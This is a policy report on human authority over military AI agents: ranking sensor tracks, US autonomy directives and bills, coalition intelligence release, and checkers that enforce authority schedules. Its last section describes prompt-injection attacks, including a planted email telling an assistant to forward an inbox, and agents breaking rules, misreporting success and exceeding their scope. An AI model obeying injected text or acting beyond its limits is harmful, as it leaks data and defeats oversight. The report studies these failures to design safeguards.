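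A deadline gives the top track a further advantage. If the boat will reach the pier in four minutes, the duty officer has time to study only one track properly, and she will take the first. She then considers whether to attack the boat without asking whether she should have spent the time on the aircraft. The deadline also makes waiting feel like a decision to lose the pier. The display should therefore list options short of shooting next to the time remaining, such as calling the boat by radio, sending a patrol vessel or moving people off the pier.

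### Pointing a sensor at a track

The obvious response to an uncertain track is to look at it again. Choosing which tracks to look at again requires a slightly different ranking from the one for analysts, because a second look is most useful when the agent is unsure. A rough measure of its value is the track's score multiplied by the probability that the track is not hostile. The boat gets 4.0 × 0.5 = 2.0, the aircraft 2.0 × 0.8 = 1.6 and the drone 2.7 × 0.1 = 0.27. The drone drops from second place to last because another picture of it would probably change nothing. This measure is only a starting point, since it leaves out how much a particular sensor could reveal.

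Pointing a sensor is itself an action, and others may see it as hostile. The clearest case is a fire-control radar, which guides weapons. The crew it is aimed at can detect the beam and may think a missile is about to follow. In December 2018 Japan accused a South Korean destroyer of aiming such a radar at a Japanese patrol aircraft. South Korea denied it, and the dispute lasted for years. A drone that flies towards a foreign warship for a better picture could cause similar alarm.

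If the agent turns a camera towards the boat, the camera may no longer cover a road that a patrol is about to use. If the sensor is on an armed drone, moving it closer for a better view also brings the drone's weapon within range of the boat.

Passive sensors, such as cameras, emit nothing and can usually turn back in seconds. An agent can therefore point them automatically within its own area, provided that it doesn't take one away from a task that a person has set. It can move an unarmed drone automatically if the drone stays well away from borders and foreign forces. The schedule might look like this, with invented limits and without the columns for basis and expiry date:

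| Action and objects | Authority level | Conditions | Approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank tracks in the strait | Recommend | The list shows probability and threat value separately. Three of its 20 places go to low-ranked tracks picked at random. | None; the analyst chooses what to examine |
| Turn a camera or another passive sensor | Act and report | Only inside the assigned area. No task set by a person loses its sensor. | None |
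| Move an unarmed drone inside the approved area | Act and report | At least 10 km from borders and foreign forces. At most six moves an hour. | None |
| Move an unarmed drone anywhere else | Act after approval | No answer counts as a refusal | Surveillance duty officer |
| Move an armed drone or aim a fire-control radar | Withheld | None | Not applicable |
| Nominate a target, assign a weapon or fire | Withheld | None | Not applicable |

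### What the display should show

In July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The US Navy's investigation found that the ship's system had correctly recorded the aircraft as climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them, and the correct information didn't reach the captain in time.

A display of ranked tracks should therefore show probability and threat value in separate columns, alongside the rank and score, so that nobody mistakes a 4.0 for a confidence level. Next to "armed boat, 50%", the officer should also see the alternatives, such as "fishing boat, 35%" and "police launch, 15%".

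She also needs to know how old the data is. A boat at 30 knots covers about 600 metres in 40 seconds, so another boat may now be at a position reported 40 seconds ago. If two reports support the same identification, the display should show whether they come from two sensors or from one sensor by two routes.

The reasons against a "hostile" label are the hardest item to get right. The agent should list the observations that fit badly with that label, such as a transponder that matches a local fishing licence, or a course the same boat has followed every morning this week. Each observation should link to its sensor records so that she can check it. The display should also show how many tracks are not on the list.

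### Directive 3000.09

The main US rules on autonomy in weapons are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). They depend on who selects the target, meaning who identifies a particular target or group for engagement. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous system is intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected.

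In the semi-autonomous category, software may find, track and identify potential targets, bring them to an operator's attention, rank selected targets, choose the moment to fire and guide the weapon. Only the selection of targets has to stay with the operator, so the schedule above is stricter than the directive.

The two definitions are not fully consistent, because one depends on what a weapon *can* do and the other on what someone *intends* it to do. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius, a drone that the company Anduril describes as able to carry out its whole mission under supervision. According to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, an operator still makes the final decision to attack. Whether the Altius is semi-autonomous or autonomous therefore depends on what it is permitted to do,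 which a commander or a software update could change.

A second problem is what counts as a group of targets. An operator may select "a particular formation of enemy tanks", but not every tank of a certain model. A Just Security article describes a hypothetical swarm of drones that a brigade launches at a formation seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered, and the directive doesn't settle whether the drones may hunt for them one by one. If they do, software has to determine which tanks belonged to the original formation, which looks very much like selecting targets.

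An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. A substantial change to its algorithms or intended targets requires a new review. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. So are supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles with people aboard against very fast or massed attacks, as long as they fire at objects rather than people. The Deputy Secretary can waive the review in urgent cases.

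When the Department released this version, Michael Horowitz, then the official responsible for it, told Breaking Defense and other outlets that it doesn't prohibit any particular weapon system. Later that year, Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), so outsiders can't tell how often the review stops a weapon.

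A more recent Pentagon statement, in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, cites the directive to support its claim that a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", not a human in the loop, and it sets out how to approve weapons that attack without further human input.

A ranking agent that runs on a server may fall outside all of this. The directive doesn't cover unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities or systems that aren't weapon systems, so it probably leaves out the surveillance drones and the network-defence agent too. According to Just Security, it's unclear where agents that propose courses of action to commanders belong.

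### The June memorandum and the April doctrine

President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* on June 5, 2026. It gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. In late July, Just Security still described the update as pending. No report of a new version seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

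One may exist anyway, since the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. A classified annex to the memorandum was also due by September 3, so some of the rules may stay secret. For now, a schedule should cite the 2023 text by date, and the schedule's owner should check the Department's list of directives before relying on that text.

The memorandum requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that someone can monitor and correct what they do. It also directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that the armed forces depend on. A commander who counts on a vendor's safeguards to stop an agent from nominating targets may therefore find that the contract has removed them. Nguyen and Horowitz point out in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that accountability for AI lies with the military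 chain of command, not with outside regulators.

According to the Bloomberg report in NDTV, the revised doctrine envisions AI that starts actions, and it says that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". But it also warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight, and an appendix rejects automation as a replacement for human thinking. The doctrine calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but doesn't supply them.

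Under the doctrine, commanders remain responsible for priorities, effects and timing in their areas. If those priorities include the order in which her forces deal with targets, a commander using a ranking agent should know which formula produces that order and who chose the threat values.

### The draft defence bill

Congress has tried to define human judgment more closely. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the defence authorization bill for the 2027 fiscal year. Its framework for autonomous weapons and military AI, as described by Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, would require:

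- supervision by human operators, with enough monitoring data to make it possible
- a way to intervene or end the action, and fail-safe mechanisms for manual control
- records of the data and logic behind target selection
- compliance with international law, the rules of engagement and Department policy

The third item would be the most useful for a ranking agent, because after a mistaken attack investigators could see the target's score, which tracks ranked below it and what the display showed. The draft would also create a repository of failures and near misses. It would forbid using AI or autonomy for the decision to launch a nuclear weapon, but not for nuclear targeting.

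The draft urges the Department to "maximize uses" of military AI and largely supports its plans for agents. The committee would rely on the Pentagon's operational test office to check the systems, although the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. The House committee's shorter version tells the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when it updates the directive, but leaves more of the detail to the Pentagon.

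None of this is law yet. In mid-November the two chambers still had to agree on a text and pass it, and the dispute over total defence spending was making that harder, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). No final version seems to have emerged by early December. The bill lapses if Congress doesn't pass it before the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027.

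The Senate's provisions might survive that. They largely follow a bill that Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons introduced in June, and Reed is in line to chair the committee after the Democrats' victory in November, as Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) explains.

The Senate draft recommended a command for robotics and autonomous systems, and the Pentagon is moving ahead with a related idea. Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command in September, and an internal memo sets a target of October 1, 2027, for its first operations. If Congress doesn't legislate, Hegseth can delegate the authorities he already has, according to the memo (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Without legislation, the proposed safeguards would take effect only if the Department adopted them voluntarily.

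### Britain, Australia and the Red Cross

British policy resembles the American standard but covers more software. *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, a 2022 policy statement from the Ministry of Defence, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This may mean live supervision, or limits that people set before the weapon starts. The ministry says it does not intend to develop fully autonomous weapons, although the US directive would class a weapon that attacks within preset limits as autonomous. JSP 936, a British directive from 2024, applies to AI throughout defence, so it covers a ranking agent whether or not anyone considers the agent part of a weapon.

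Australia puts less weight on any single moment of human control. In a 2019 paper for talks at the United Nations, it described a "system of control" that begins with legal review and design, continues through training and limits on use, and ends with an evaluation after the operation. This approach catches problems that a final approval would miss, such as threat values that nobody has reviewed. But it spreads responsibility among many people, each of whom may assume another has checked the target.

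In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross called for new binding rules that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently predict, and any autonomous weapon that targets human beings. The rules would limit the targets, area, duration and scale of other autonomous weapons, and restrict their use where civilians are present. They would forbid a weapon from attacking the fast boat by itself in a busy strait, while British policy might allow the attack if someone had set the limits well enough.

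The Red Cross proposal covers weapons that apply force without human intervention, so it doesn't cover an agent that only ranks tracks for an officer. The organization has argued separately that AI should support human judgment in armed conflict, not replace it.

### Whether AI should start the action

The strongest case for letting AI act without waiting for human approval is defence against missiles. If a ship has 20 seconds before a missile arrives, the crew may die if an officer has to approve each shot. Even the 2023 directive allows for this by exempting supervised defences against such attacks from senior review. People disagree about how far the same reasoning extends.

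*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that people will have to move from approving drones' actions to supervising them. Drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, and the Ukrainians use hundreds of thousands of them every month. A single small attack drone can need three to six people. When jamming cuts the link to the operator, most drones crash or drift away. CSIS says the US should start experimenting now because waiting has consequences too.

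Much of this can be true with the approval still in place. The people behind each drone include a pilot, someone who watches the sensors, an engineer and a commander who decides whether to attack. Software could do most of the first two jobs and leave that decision to the commander. An operator can also choose the target before jamming cuts the link. Just Security describes how Ukrainian operators did this in a June 2025 attack on Russian airfields, using drones that could adjust their course after losing the signal.

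The case for autonomy is hard to rebut for targets that appear after the link is lost. A force that refuses to let its drones attack such targets will miss some that an enemy with fewer scruples will hit. It is unclear how large that disadvantage is today. CSIS says that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, but later says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. The claim about Russia's V2U drone, which Just Security attributes to Ukrainian intelligence, is difficult for outsiders to verify.

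### Whether support tools already erode judgment

Critics of decision support think the debate about autonomous weapons starts too late in the targeting process. At a congressional hearing on September 16, 2026, witnesses argued that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that as AI identifies and recommends more targets, it leaves people less time to intervene. The track example supports part of this view. Before the officer approves anything, the agent has chosen which tracks she sees and in what order, and automation bias may lead her to accept its ranking without enough scrutiny.

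But analysts who face 200 tracks without software also leave most of them unexamined, and nobody records which ones. According to the Bloomberg report, some targeting experts hope that more AI would catch errors, for example by checking a proposed target against public sites such as Google Maps and flagging anything odd for a person. An agent that looks only for reasons not to attack would be a good use of the technology, because its mistakes would mostly cause delays. Like the convoy agent, it would still need limits on its outside queries.

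The strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, during the 2026 war can't yet be used as evidence for or against AI targeting. It killed an estimated 120 children at a school beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. The Pentagon announced an investigation, but no investigation appears to have published a finding on whether AI played any role.

### Treating the whole chain as a weapon

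CSIS also proposes changing how Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon. The directive's test is whether a system can select and engage targets, but people usually apply it to the drone or missile. CSIS would apply it to any agent that can do both, including software that only gives the orders. If one program picks the targets and another directs the drones, officials should judge the two together. Otherwise, a contractor could split an autonomous weapon into parts that don't meet the definition individually.

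This is a sensible way to close a gap, but the paper is inconsistent about which agents it covers. The formal definition covers agents that both select and engage targets, which leaves out an agent that only ranks tracks. A broader sentence would include any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill". That covers the ranking agent, but also the agent that plans ammunition deliveries and perhaps the one that forecasts the weather. If agents like these all count as weapon systems, reviewers will have too little time for the systems that choose targets.

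A narrower rule would count software as part of a weapon system if its output can change which target somebody attacks. This would include the ranking agent but usually not the ammunition planner. The ranking agent would probably still count as part of a semi-autonomous system, because a person selects the target, so it would need no senior review. The rule would mainly subject the agent to the directive's other requirements, such as realistic testing against an adversary who adapts, a legal review and a display that trained operators can readily understand.

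The main objection to holding ranking agents to the standards for weapons is delay. Developers may change an agent every few weeks, and a full set of tests after each change would leave units with old software. The owners of the schedule could limit the full tests to changes that affect the scores, the threat values or the display, and use quicker checks for the rest. Applying the weapons standards doesn't require a new definition, because nothing in the directive stops a commander from holding a ranking agent to them.

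## Data fusion: checking whether intelligence can be released to coalition partners

The ranked list of tracks stays inside one headquarters, where an officer can still correct it. A data-fusion agent's reports may also go to other countries' forces, and nobody can take back a report after a foreign officer has read it. The agent can therefore block a release by itself, but a person should approve most releases.

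### What the labels mean

US intelligence carries two kinds of label. The classification (Confidential, Secret or Top Secret) reflects how much damage a leak could do. The release marking determines which foreign governments may have the information. A British officer with a Secret clearance still can't receive a Secret report unless its release marking includes Britain.

The markings come from a manual by ODNI (2021), the office of the US Director of National Intelligence. The manual took effect at the end of 2016, so some details may have changed. These four markings matter most here:

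| Marking | Meaning |
|---|---|
| REL TO USA, GBR | Britain may have the information, but no other foreign country may |
| NOFORN | No foreign government or foreign national may have it |
| DISPLAY ONLY GBR | A British officer may look at it but not keep a copy |
| ORCON | The agency that produced it controls where it goes next |

The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) spells out ORCON as "Dissemination and Extraction of Information Controlled by Originator". Because this covers extraction, an agent may need the originator's permission to copy even one sentence from an ORCON report into a fused report.

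Each paragraph, heading and chart has its own marking, and a banner at the top and bottom of the page gives the overall marking. A single NOFORN paragraph makes the banner NOFORN. The other paragraphs keep their own markings, so an analyst can still extract the ones that a partner is allowed to receive.

Software can use these labels only if it can read them and they stay with the data. The NATO standard STANAG 4774 defines a label format that lets any member's software identify whose security policy applies, what the classification is and which countries may have the data. A second standard, STANAG 4778, defines how to bind the label to a file, a message or part of a document. The binding can include a digital signature, which is a code computed from the label and the data with a secret key. The code no longer matches if someone later alters the label or the data, but it can't show that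 the label was correct when it was signed.

### The label rule

Suppose an agent in a coalition headquarters fuses two Secret reports about missile launchers moving towards a port. One is based on satellite pictures and may go to the US, the UK and Australia. The other is based on intercepted radio and may go to the US, the UK and Canada. The fused report may go only to countries that are on both lists:

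{US, UK, Australia} ∩ {US, UK, Canada} = {US, UK}

Its banner is therefore SECRET//REL TO USA, GBR. Releasing it to Australia would reveal what was in the intercept, and releasing it to Canada would reveal what was in the pictures. If the lists had only the US in common, the report would be NOFORN. The manual also makes a report NOFORN if some parts are marked REL TO and others have no release marking, so a forgotten label can't make a report releasable to foreign partners.

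Software can misapply this simple rule if it only compares codes. The code FVEY stands for the Five Eyes countries (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). If one source is releasable to FVEY and another to GBR, the software finds no match and withholds the report from the UK. The manual allows software to expand FVEY into its members first. A code such as NATO is harder to expand because the membership changes. Someone who labelled a report for NATO in 2020 was probably not thinking of Sweden, which joined later, so a person should decide whether Sweden may have it.

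Each additional source can only shorten the list of partners allowed to receive a report. If each source has a 90% chance of being releasable to Australia, a report based on two sources has an 81% chance, and a report based on 20 has only a 12% chance. The real figure is probably higher, since sources on the same subject tend to have similar labels. Still, an agent built to combine many sources will tend to produce reports that very few partners are allowed to receive.

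The usual remedy is to write a separate version for each partner. The Australian version, which would leave out the intercept, should be written by a fresh instance of the agent with access only to sources cleared for release to Australia. If the agent that read the intercept just deletes the sentences citing it, the remaining text may still sound surer about the launchers' destination than the pictures justify.

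### Going through a check

The British and Australian liaison officers have both asked for the fused report. The check then goes as follows:

1. Read the label of each source and each paragraph. Both sources have one.
2. Verify that the labels are intact. The signatures match, so nobody has changed "GBR" to "GBR, AUS" along the way.
3. Apply the label rule and compare the result with the recipients. Britain is on the list and Australia isn't.
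4. Inspect the content for anything that the labels miss.
5. Block, refer or release. The software blocks the Australian copy and refers the British one to a person.

The first three steps need only ordinary software. A language model shouldn't do them, because it might misread a label or follow an instruction hidden in a document. In the fourth step, a model is useful for comparing the text with its sources and pointing out suspicious phrases. It should be able to add objections but not remove any.

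| What the check finds | What happens |
|---|---|
| The recipient's country is not on the list | Block |
| A label is missing, or its signature doesn't match | Block, and tell the office that owns the source |
| A source carries ORCON | Refer to the agency that produced it |
| The text may reveal more than the labels allow for | Refer to the disclosure officer |
| Nothing is wrong, but the item contains free text | Refer to the disclosure officer |
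| Nothing is wrong, and the item belongs to a pre-approved class | Release |

### What the labels miss

The British copy passes the label rule but might still be unsafe to send. One danger is that combined information can reveal more than its separate parts, as in the earlier example where maintenance, supply and deployment records together show which units will struggle. ODNI's manual calls this classification by compilation. If the combination reveals something no existing classification guide covers, the manual requires referral to an original classification authority, an official with the power to classify new information. An agent therefore can't settle such a case, however good its judgement.

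A partner may also receive the parts of such a combination on different days, so the software needs a log of everything each partner has received, and the content check has to compare new items with that log.

Wording can expose a source even when the fact itself is harmless. A report that "the minister plans to resign" could have many sources, but "the minister told his brother over dinner that he plans to resign" points to the brother, a waiter or a microphone. Precision can also expose a source, since a position given to the nearest metre shows how accurate the sensor is. The content check should therefore flag quotations, exact times and exact positions so that they can be removed or made less precise, where possible, in the version for partners.

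Labels can also be wrong. In August 2026 the US Air Force told industry that the current way of classifying information leads to high error rates and frequent over-classification. If software applies the label rule perfectly to a wrong label, it will produce a wrong answer that looks as certain as a correct one.

### Blocking and releasing

Suppose the check handles 1,000 items a day. If it wrongly withholds 5% of them, 50 items are delayed, though someone can appeal to have them released. If it wrongly releases 0.2%, two items reach people who shouldn't have them, and that can't be undone. Over 30 days, these errors add up to 1,500 delays and 60 leaks.

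The approval rule from earlier in the report shows how harmful a leak has to be before review is worthwhile. Suppose 0.2% of proposed releases are wrong and a reviewer catches half of those. Each review takes three minutes, and the wait costs the partner half an hour of staff time. Review then pays if a wrong release does more harm than about 549 hours of work:

(0.998 × 0.5 + 0.05) ÷ (0.002 × 0.5) = 549

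If a leak exposes an informant, the informant may be killed, and the agency may need years to find a replacement. A human reviewer should therefore have to approve any report that might expose someone before it is released, regardless of the calculation's result. A leaked weather report does far less than 549 hours of harm, and having a person review it wastes time.

Blocking a report is usually easier to undo than leaking one. But the partner usually can't appeal, because it doesn't know the report exists. The software should therefore immediately tell the analyst who tried to send the report why it was blocked. Some reports also lose their value quickly. A warning about an ambush at noon is useless at one o'clock, even if the block is then lifted. Urgent items that fail the check should go straight to someone who can approve a shorter version, such as "avoid the northern road until three".

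That person is usually a foreign disclosure officer, who has written authority to decide what particular partners may have. The U.S. Army's *Foreign Disclosure Division* defines success as a balance between supporting cooperation with other countries and protecting the technology and information that give US forces their advantage. *Technology Release and Foreign Disclosure* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, describes how these officers handle arms sales. An officer first looks for a policy or an earlier decision that covers the request. If one exists and it falls within her delegated authority, she can approve the request. Otherwise she has to get a new policy adopted or ask specialist committees, any of which can refuse.

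Daily intelligence moves much faster than arms sales, but an agent could again help by finding the relevant policy and earlier releases before the officer opens the case. GAO found that officers can't always see the policies they need, because each military department keeps its own database. An agent that could search all of them would be a tempting target for spies and would need the same limits as the officer it works for.

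### What partners lose

Withholding too much looks safe to the office responsible because somebody else bears the harm. If the US knows about a minefield and the software blocks the report, a partner's ship may hit a mine. Partners who receive little may share less in return. Staff who can't get a report through the system may read it out over the phone, without a release check or a record.

Daniel Simpson, a retired US Air Force general, told a conference held by AFCEA, a defence communications association, that looser US release rules were one reason Ukraine had been so effective. That is one officer's opinion, and the effect of the rules would be hard to separate from that of the weapons. He also thought the change had given disclosure officers more work. *DOD, Partners Find Data Sharing Challenging* (Vergun, 2024) reports that Bill Streilein, then chief technology officer of the Pentagon's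 AI office, called classification a barrier to sharing and said it was "not so much a technical challenge". If he is right, faster software will achieve little unless the policies change too.

*ICD 710*, the Intelligence Community directive that governs the US markings, lists maximizing information sharing as a purpose of the labels, along with protecting sources and methods. A unit that counts only leaks is therefore not measuring whether its labels help it share information.

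Outsiders can't tell how well the balance works in practice. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's Intelligence Sharing with Coalition Partners* (2026) is classified and has no redacted version.

### When release can be automatic

At three minutes each, 1,000 items would take one officer 50 hours to review, or more than six working days. Disclosure officers are already scarce. GAO reports that the Navy estimated a shortfall of 126 full-time staff for technology release and disclosure work, and that some disclosure officers move on just as they become proficient. During the war in Ukraine, officials cut some reviews from a year to weeks or even hours by working overtime and delaying other cases.

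Automatic release is defensible when a reliable source has labelled the item correctly, the item has a standard format without free text, and a disclosure officer has approved the recipient for that kind of item in advance. A message that gives the position of a friendly supply ship could qualify. Its fields for the ship, place, time and speed are fixed, so there is no free text that could hint at an informant, and software can round the position before sending it.

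Since the 1990s the US Navy has used Radiant Mercury, a software guard that edits formatted messages according to fixed rules and passes them between networks with different classifications. It needs no language model, and adding one would probably make this kind of release less predictable.

The officer still decides, but about a class of items rather than each one. GAO describes a similar practice in arms sales, where "anticipatory policies" set out a baseline review for specific technologies and groups of countries before anyone asks for them. One official estimated that over 70% of cases continue existing sales and are approved on that basis. If 700 of the 1,000 daily items were as routine, the remaining 300 would take 15 hours to review, or about a day's work for two officers.

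Approving a class also multiplies any mistake in the approval. If the officer overlooks that one ship in the class secretly carries special forces, every message about that ship is a leak. Thousands of harmless positions can also show where patrols never go. The schedule should therefore limit the volume and require regular samples, as in these rows with invented limits and without the columns for basis and expiry date:

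| Action and objects | Authority level | Conditions | Approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block an item | Act and report | The sending analyst sees the reason immediately. Urgent items go straight to the disclosure officer. | None |
| Write a version for one partner | Prepare | The instance that writes it can read only what that partner may have | None |
| Release a report with free text | Act after approval | The officer sees the exact text and the label of each source. No answer counts as a refusal. | Foreign disclosure officer |
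| Release a supply ship's position in the standard format | Act and report | The label's signature matches. The partner and the ship are on the approved lists. At most 200 messages a day. An officer checks one in 50, picked at random. | None; the disclosure officer has approved the class in advance |
| Change or remove a source's label | Withheld | None | Not applicable |

### The October 2026 pilot

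Intelligence agencies have long used software to enforce markings. In its manual, ODNI tells them to make their systems reject wrongly marked information but grants exceptions. One lets the agency that handles satellite imagery use markings that support its sharing arrangements with foreign partners. A check that ignored this exception would have blocked imagery that partners were supposed to get.

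AI tools that help people choose or review labels are newer. A 2024 Defense Department presentation to the Public Interest Declassification Board (PIDB, 2024) mentions tests of tools to help the people who decide which old secrets to publish. Their offices had a rapidly growing number of electronic records but the same resources as before.

The largest step so far is a memo that Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg signed on October 5, 2026. It orders a pilot of the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI tools that the Air Force developed. According to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*, a limited version must be in use within 180 days, by April 3, 2027. The Air Force secretary runs the pilot, and the under secretary for intelligence and security oversees it. Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified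 information handling* (November 24, 2026) suggests that the rollout has begun.

If the pilot succeeds, ACME will become the "single, digital authoritative reference" for all the Department's original classification decisions. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, writes that specially designated officials have historically made these decisions. "Reference" could mean a library where officials look up each other's decisions, which is "read" or "recommend" in this report's terms, or software that makes the decisions, which could be as high as "act and report". The Department didn't immediately say which AI models the pilot would use.

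Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Lawrence that automation could reduce mislabelling and speed up sharing with coalition partners. He also warned that software might misclassify information faster, and that adversaries might steal information from partners with weaker security or piece together secrets from many declassified fragments. His first warning deserves the most attention because a faulty model could mislabel every report of the same kind, rather than just one as a tired clerk would.

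ACME assigns classifications, but even a correct classification doesn't determine which partners may receive a report. ACME could still help with releases, because better labels would make the label rule more reliable. If the same model writes the labels and later inspects the content, though, it will probably miss the same things both times, so a person or a different system should do one of the two tasks.

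Neither the memo, as reported, nor anything else published so far seems to include a measured error rate for ACME. There is no good figure for people either. The Air Force's notice mentions high error rates, but press reports of it give no number. GAO says the Department is developing standard measures for its disclosure work, but the examples it lists cover numbers of requests and lengths of delays, not wrong releases. The pilot could give a first idea of how well people do the job if two officers independently labelled the same sample of documents, without seeing ACME's answers, and their disagreements were counted.

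### Agents of several nations

Coalition partners will soon find it easier to exchange data directly. The Pentagon's network agency, DISA, plans to release a first version of its Coalition Information Environment in early 2027, beginning in the Pacific. MeriTalk's *DISA Prepares for MPE Rollout in Pacific, European Theaters* reports that the agency has demonstrated near-real-time sharing with partners who use their own equipment. It also describes ACP 240, a standard that supports encrypting each piece of information and controlling who can open it. The owner of a report could then withdraw access from a partner who hasn't opened it yet. That makes a wrong release slightly more reversible, but only until someone reads the report.

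Suppose the American, British and Australian headquarters each have an agent, and the agents send each other summaries. The American agent sends Britain the fused report on the missile launchers, correctly labelled for the US and UK. The British agent paraphrases one sentence of it in its own daily summary, which it sends to Australia. The signature covered the original text, so the new sentence has no label unless something adds one. Australia now has the intercept, although both agents may have followed all their rules for forwarding documents.

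Under ODNI's manual, paraphrasing is derivative classification, so the new text must carry the markings of its source. A British agent follows British rules, but Britain and the United States can agree on the same principle. Working out which sources a sentence came from is harder, because a language model mixes everything it has read and its own list of sources may be incomplete.

A cautious solution is to have ordinary software label each output as releasable only to countries allowed to see everything the agent has read since its memory was last cleared. This can't miss a source, but the labels soon become too strict. After the agent reads one NOFORN document, even a weather summary is labelled NOFORN. Agents should therefore use a separate session and memory for each group of partners, and any sub-agents should inherit the session's limits. Translations, including any from the tool DISA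 is exploring that is built on Google's Gemini technology, should keep the classification and release limits of the originals.

Intelligence can also return to the country it came from as a seemingly new report. Britain summarizes the American report for Australia, which sends it back to the US as an Australian assessment. The American agent may count it as a second source and raise its confidence without new evidence. Each summary should carry a random identifier for every original source, so that agents can recognize a source they already have without the identifier revealing what it is.

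Richard and colleagues warn that delegation between agents shortens the time between a failure and its effect on what commanders see. In this example, the sentence could pass through three countries before a person reads it. Until there is better evidence, a free-text summary sent between two nations' agents needs the same approval as any other report.

### Questions that leak

A coalition partner can learn secrets from an agent's refusal to answer, even without receiving a report. Suppose a British officer can question an American agent that has read everything, including intelligence that can't be released to Britain. She asks whether the southern road is safe on Thursday, and the agent replies that it knows of no threat. She asks about the northern road, and it replies that it can't discuss that. She now knows that some of the restricted intelligence concerns the northern road.

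The agent could give the same reply in both cases, such as "I have no information on that road that I can share." This hides the difference, but a patient questioner can still uncover secrets if the agent uses secret sources for other answers. Suppose a submarine is somewhere in an area of 1,024 squares. If the agent answers yes or no to questions such as "Would an exercise in the western half disturb anyone?", each answer can rule out half of the remaining squares. Ten answers that each look harmless alone are enough to find the submarine.

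Limiting the number of questions slows this kind of extraction, though several officers can split the questions between them. Filtering the sources before they reach the model is safer. An agent that answers British officers should have access only to what Britain may have, so that no question can extract the rest. No public test seems to have measured how often military agents leak information in this way, which is another reason not to rely on the model to withhold it.

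But the filter can make an answer dangerously wrong. If the only report of mines on the northern road is NOFORN, the British agent will find no threat there in the sources it can read, and the officer may send a patrol. A second agent on the American side, with no channel to the partner, could compare the answers with the withheld sources and alert the disclosure officer when they conflict. She can then decide whether to warn the British, and how to do so without revealing the source.

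## Building the limits into the system

An authority schedule limits an agent only if something enforces it. The easiest method is to paste the schedule into the prompt, the text that tells the model what to do, and trust the model to comply. Putting a separate program between the agent and its tools is safer, because the program blocks any forbidden action the agent attempts.

### Why an instruction is not a limit

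A model can misread or overlook an instruction. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested a customer-service agent for a simulated airline. The prompt contained the airline's rules, including those on cancellations, but the cancellation tool accepted any correctly formatted request. The agent, which used a small model, got 29.6% of its tasks right. In 78% of the failures, the booking database ended up wrong and no tool reported an error, so someone reading the agent's final message could easily have thought the task had succeeded.

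Stronger models break fewer rules but still break some. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) gave four models the rules of the same airline. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, broke at least one rule in 9 of 50 tasks.

Text that the agent retrieves can also contain instructions. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that reads a user's recent emails to summarize them. One email contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider. The model receives that instruction in the same stream of text as the real emails, and it may forward the inbox and then finish the summary, so the user notices nothing. An enemy could plant a similar instruction in a road report that the convoy agent reads.

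*Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tried such attacks on four models, with 500 attempts per model in each of two designs. On average, carefully written attacks succeeded 90.55% of the time against agents that chose one step at a time and 79.05% of the time against agents that planned first. The more capable models tended to be easier to manipulate because they were better at following complex instructions.

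In 2026, frontier agents acted outside the scope people had set for them, both in tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute and in real incidents. Blycha and colleagues cite some of these incidents.

### From a proposed action to a result

Suppose the force-allocation agent wants to move a maintenance company. With a separate checking program in place, the order goes through these steps:

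1. The agent calls the tool that sends orders, giving the company, the destination and the start time. The call goes to the checker first.
2. The checker reads the agent's credential, a digital pass that the agent can't alter, to establish which agent is calling.
3. It finds the row of the authority schedule that covers this action and this company.
4. It tests the row's conditions and expiry date.
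5. It allows, holds, refers or refuses the call.
6. It records the call, the result and the reason in a log on another machine, where the agent can't change or delete anything.

"Allow" means the tool runs. "Hold" means the call waits at the approval gate. "Refer" means the checker passes the proposal to a person, who can carry it out from her own account. "Refuse" means the call ends and the agent gets the reason, so it can try something else.

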